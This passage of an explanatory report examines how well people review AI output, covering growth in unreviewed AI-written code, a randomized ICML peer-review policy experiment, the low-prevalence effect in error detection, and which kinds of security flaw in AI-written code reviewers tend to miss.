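Because the total number of changes grew so much, these percentages understate the increase in code that people did not review or comment on. Of every 100 changes at the start, roughly 11 had no human review and 61 had no written comment. By the end, there were about 310 changes for every 100 at the start, and roughly 99 of them had no human review and 245 had no written comment. People commented on more changes than before, but the number without comments quadrupled.

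The reviewers seem to have given AI-written code at least as much scrutiny as other code. After adjusting for size, changes labeled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. This agrees with the eye-tracking study in which programmers looked longer at passages labeled as AI-generated. The thinner review at this company appears to result more from volume than from misplaced trust.

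Despite all this, the share of changes that undid an earlier one (reverts) fell slightly. As He and colleagues argue, this is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they also warn that reverts are a crude measure. Somebody has to notice a flaw before reverting the change, and a program with a security hole usually still works. A programmer who does notice a flaw may prefer to write a fix. At the usage levels of April 2026, the number of bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes and 1.4-fold for reverts. The researchers could not tell how many of those fixes were for old problems and how many were for new AI-written code.

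Growth in the number of changes also distorts the percentage that are undone. Suppose 1% of changes are bad enough to undo and this takes two months to discover. A company that merges 1,000 changes in May and 2,000 in July will undo 10 in July, which is 0.5% of that month's total. The figure would still be 0.5% if 2% of July's changes were bad, because those wouldn't be discovered until September. The company in the study grew more slowly, so the distortion there would be milder.

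### A randomized experiment in peer review

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment on people doing real work. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 papers in 2026 and set two policies for the researchers who reviewed them. The conservative policy banned language models, while the permissive one let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

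The organizers randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive one. All of them would accept either policy, and their papers allowed both. The main comparison uses 940 papers that had reviews from both groups. On a scale from 1 to 6, scores under the permissive policy were 0.002 points higher on average (95% interval −0.067 to 0.071). Reviewers' confidence was also nearly identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were 199 characters longer, but the senior researchers overseeing the process did not rate them as better.

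In a separate comparison, the organizers moved 1,686 randomly chosen papers to the conservative policy and left 15,191 under the permissive one. They accepted 27.0% of papers under the conservative policy and 26.5% under the permissive one. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and this time they received slightly higher quality ratings. The extra length could account for about half of the difference in ratings.

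These results show the effect of assigning reviewers a policy, which many of them ignored. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the conservative policy admitted using a language model, compared with 91.5% of those under the permissive one. The difference appears much smaller when measured by a program that detects AI-written text, which classified 48.2% of reviews from the randomized conservative group as written by a person, compared with 35.4% from the permissive group.

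If the policy affected scores only by changing the behavior of a share π of reviewers, its effect on those reviewers is the measured difference divided by π. With the survey's gap of 69 percentage points as π, the interval for the effect on scores widens to about ±0.1. With the detector's gap of 13 points, it widens to about ±0.5, enough to matter for a borderline paper. The true share is probably between the two, because the detector misses reviewers who used a model only to understand a paper, while the survey includes many people who had chosen their policy and so had more reason to follow it.

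The average difference could also be zero because the models raised the scores of some papers and lowered those of others. The researchers did not control or record what the models told reviewers. They measured the content of the reviews only by length, quality ratings and the detector, so the experiment cannot show whether reviewers with a model raised different points, missed more errors or wrote more similar criticisms. Reviewers were not supposed to ask the models for judgments, but 36.5% of survey respondents under the permissive policy reported at least one forbidden use.

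Another conference, AAAI, supplied complete AI-written reviews alongside the human ones. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 13.8% of survey respondents said the AI review had changed their view of the paper and 55.6% said it had not. These answers are weak evidence, because few people in the co-writing experiments noticed that the suggestions were one-sided.

Planted errors would reveal more, and researchers have used them in peer review. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews found a flaw planted in a paper. When unaided reviewers detect so few errors, a model can't reduce detection much further.

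### What happens when errors become rare?

Most laboratory studies used a high error rate so that researchers could observe enough misses. For example, the doctors who received flawed advice were shown errors in half of their cases. If current models are wrong less often in ordinary use, reviewers may behave differently.

A similar problem occurs in visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the classic experiment, in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern as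 beginners.

Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving similar reviewers the same errors in language-model output at different rates. The closest work concerns labels for training AI. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studies people looking for rare cancerous cells in images, and points out that annotators who all see few of these cells may start making the same mistakes. A majority vote would then correct fewer misses than one might hope.

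A reviewer can catch a smaller share of errors and still let fewer through, if the model makes fewer errors to begin with. Suppose she checks 1,000 outputs. If 10% are wrong and she catches 60% of the errors, 40 get through. If the model improves until only 1% are wrong, and she becomes less careful and catches 30%, 7 get through. Even if she stopped reviewing, only 10 would get through. But if the error rate fell only to 6%, catching 30% would let 42 through, slightly more than before.

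She may not have become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Caruso and colleagues report that the effect comes mainly from a change in how much evidence people require before they report a target. In a simple model, each output gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is, and she flags whatever exceeds a threshold. The impressions follow a bell curve for right outputs, and the same curve shifted up by 1.5 standard deviations for wrong ones. A threshold about 1.25 standard deviations above the average right output catches 60% of the errors and flags 11% of the right outputs. Raising the threshold to about 2.02 catches 30% of the errors and flags 2% of the right outputs.

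| Per 1,000 outputs | Errors that get through | Right outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% wrong, lower threshold | 40 | 96 |
| 1% wrong, lower threshold | 4 | 105 |
| 1% wrong, higher threshold | 7 | 21 |
| 1% wrong, lower threshold, but she ignores half of the outputs | 7 | 53 |
| 1% wrong, no review | 10 | 0 |

When errors are rare, keeping the lower threshold catches three more of them but produces 84 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a false alarm, but raising the threshold could well be a sensible response to a better model. Inattention is harder to defend because it misses as many errors as the higher threshold does and produces more false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses in a 60-person experiment to people's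 minds drifting from the task.

In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, people raised their threshold for reporting rare targets only when they learned after each answer whether they had been right. Without feedback, the threshold stayed about the same, and in some classification tasks it fell, so people began counting borderline cases as targets. A programmer soon learns about code that crashes but may never hear about a security hole. The low-prevalence effect might therefore be weaker for security holes than for ordinary bugs, but this is an untested guess.

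People also need some idea of the error rate before they can adjust to it. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70% of survey respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and 20% said rarely or never. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarizes research on older automation, which found that people rely more on a system as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement justifies. People can also miss a decline in accuracy. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a diagnostic aid became less accurate during the experiment. Only 12.5% of the 48 participants reported noticing without being asked directly, and 37.5% did when asked. A reviewer used to an agent's good work on routine code could be slow to react when the agent moves to tasks where most of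 its working code is insecure.

### Are the remaining errors more serious?

In the example of 1,000 outputs, the 7 errors that get through after the model improves would cancel the gain only if they were, on average, almost six times as harmful as the earlier 40. If the number of outputs also tripled, about 21 errors would get through, and they would need to be only about twice as harmful.

Wu and colleagues' results suggest which errors may remain in code. About 34% of attempts were both working and secure when the danger was a memory error, which a programmer can often prevent by adding a check at that point in the code. The figure was 2.4% when the program had to refuse to contact certain network addresses, and 0.7% when it had to withhold certain data. The last two kinds of flaw are harder to see in the code because the reviewer has to know what the program should refuse to do or keep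 secret, though they are not always more harmful.

Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers catch large errors more often than small ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked a language model's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts detected 29% of the ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people supervised an algorithm that predicted other people's performance. They adjusted 64% of its recommendations when the error was small and 60% when it was large. Their adjustments were also smaller when the error was large.
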